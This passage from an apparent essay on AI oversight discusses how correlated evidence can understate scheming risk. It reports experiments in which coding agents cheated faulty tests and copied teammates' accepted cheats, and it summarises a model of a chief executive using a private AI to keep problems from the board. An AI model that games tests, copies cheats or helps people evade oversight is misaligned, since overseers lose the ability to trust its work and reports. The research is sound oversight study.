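With $p = 20\%$ and $f = 50\%$, ten favourable papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.02% if the theory is certainly right, but only to about 2.5% if there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would reduce it only to about 2.4%. If five of the ten papers instead used a second, unrelated theory with its own 10% chance of being wrong, the probability would fall to about 0.4%. The inputs are invented, but the results suggest that a regulator should ask how many different assumptions the evidence depends on before counting the studies.

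Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields can correct their errors by trying things and seeing what fails, but point out that a developer might discover its error about a dangerous model only after putting the model to work. Having people carefully read a few key papers would help less than it seems, since they would have to trust the agent's choice of papers. Bowkis and colleagues don't establish how often such errors occur, but they describe how a report could mislead readers even if every study in it is sound. This problem would be hard to find by checking studies one at a time.

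### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

If people can't read everything, AI reviewers will have to do much of the checking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether agents keep to a rule after seeing others break it. The agents had to write programs that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the program give the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

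Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note to the record that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

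In another experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer running the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Agents can therefore enforce a clear rule against copies of themselves, at least when they can read the work directly. But 34% of the workers who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. Perhaps they took it as a method that worked where honest code had failed.

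Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the automatic check had already accepted it. A developer that wants its agents to report problems should therefore make sure the reports arrive before the work is approved, and remove rejected work from records that other agents read.

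Models responded very differently to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw this happen. That may not be true of all Anthropic models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents did so on the second.

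This research leaves a gap for outside checks because nobody in it reviewed the reviewers. The AI reviewer judged programs against a written rule and did not see other reviewers' verdicts. A panel of AI auditors deciding whether a safety argument is good enough would have a vaguer rule, and if its members could read one another's approvals, they might start to follow them as the workers did. An overseer could easily reduce that risk by hiding the auditors' verdicts from one another until all of them had answered.

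### A chief executive with a private AI adviser

Reviewers can catch errors only in the information they receive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how AI might affect what a chief executive tells the board. The paper is purely theoretical and uses no data from real companies.

In the model, a chief executive finds a business problem and tries to solve it. If the attempt fails, the executive can ask the board for help. The board's help is usually good, but only an executive who couldn't solve the problem needs it, so asking reveals weakness, and a tough board will respond by finding a replacement. The executive can instead ask an AI system, at no cost and without the directors ever hearing about it.

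Let $w$ be the executive's bonus for success and $B$ the value of keeping the job. The board's help succeeds with probability $1-\eta$, and the AI solves a problem that the executive could not with probability $\kappa$. The chance that the board is tough enough to dismiss the executive is $\pi$, which the owners set by choosing how independent the directors are. The executive will ask the board only if

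$$(1-\eta)w + (1-\pi)B \ge \kappa w + B.$$

On the left is the expected reward for going to the board, and on the right the reward for asking the AI and keeping quiet. Rearranging gives

$$\pi \le \frac{(1-\eta-\kappa)w}{B}.$$

As the AI improves, $\kappa$ rises, and the executive will confide only in a more lenient board. The owners therefore choose less independent directors, who keep weak executives for longer. With the values Ferreira and Li use in their graphs, the best choice of $\pi$ falls from 50% without AI to about 28% when the AI can solve a fifth of the problems that the executive cannot. Once the AI is at least as good as the board ($\kappa \ge 1-\eta$), the executive has no reason to consult the board.

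Giving the directors their own AI helps, but it reverses the effect only if AI improves their abilities much more than it improves the executive's. An AI that makes the executive better at the job can still raise the company's value, so the model doesn't imply that companies should avoid AI. *AI in the boardroom*, a plain-language article by Ferreira, recommends deliberate changes to monitoring, pay and the flow of information.

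Some of the assumptions fit frontier developers poorly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's owners can't simply choose friendlier directors, since a foundation appoints OpenAI's and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. In the model, the executive stops confiding in the board if it stays tough. Directors would then depend on information that the executive must provide, such as the safety reports promised to OpenAI's committee. The AI in the model is also a neutral adviser whose abilities everyone knows. A misaligned adviser could give the executive further reasons not to involve the board.

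In Critch's story, the directors cancel the meetings because they slow the company down. Ferreira and Li add a reason for the chief executive to want fewer meetings, which would apply well before any AI could run a company. They also cite experiments in which people who had access to an AI's answer mostly stopped admitting when they didn't know something. Those people answered more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. An executive affected in this way might not realise there was anything to ask the board.

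### From doctors to directors and regulators

None of these experiments involved directors or officials reading a developer's reports, so their percentages don't predict how often a board would miss an error. A board has some advantages over the reviewers tested. The physicians in Pakistan worked alone and had about twelve minutes per case, whereas directors can take weeks, argue with one another and hire specialists. Directors can also ask for the evidence behind a claim, as METR did at Anthropic.

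Other differences make the board's task harder. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and disagree with the AI, but a director with no technical training usually can't examine a model and form a separate opinion. Going by the evidence on expertise and difficulty, such a director would defer more than the doctors did. Errors were also common in the experiments, affecting half of the Pakistani cases and 30% of the later mammograms, whereas a developer's reports might be accurate for years before one contained a dangerous mistake. By then, readers would have built their trust on far more than ten good reports.

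The medical studies also did not deliberately use the errors that physicians were least likely to notice. A misaligned model could produce such errors on purpose, and if the argument about human approval is right, even an honest model might produce them by accident. Reviewers in the experiments therefore probably worked under easier conditions than they would face at an AI-run developer.

A board or regulator could still use versions of the methods that helped. Directors can't diagnose a model before reading the report on it, but they can write down beforehand which results would make them stop its use. They could also have a specialist work through the original records of one important test and reach a conclusion before seeing the company's. If the two conclusions differed, the board would have a specific discrepancy to investigate, even if most of its members couldn't follow the test.
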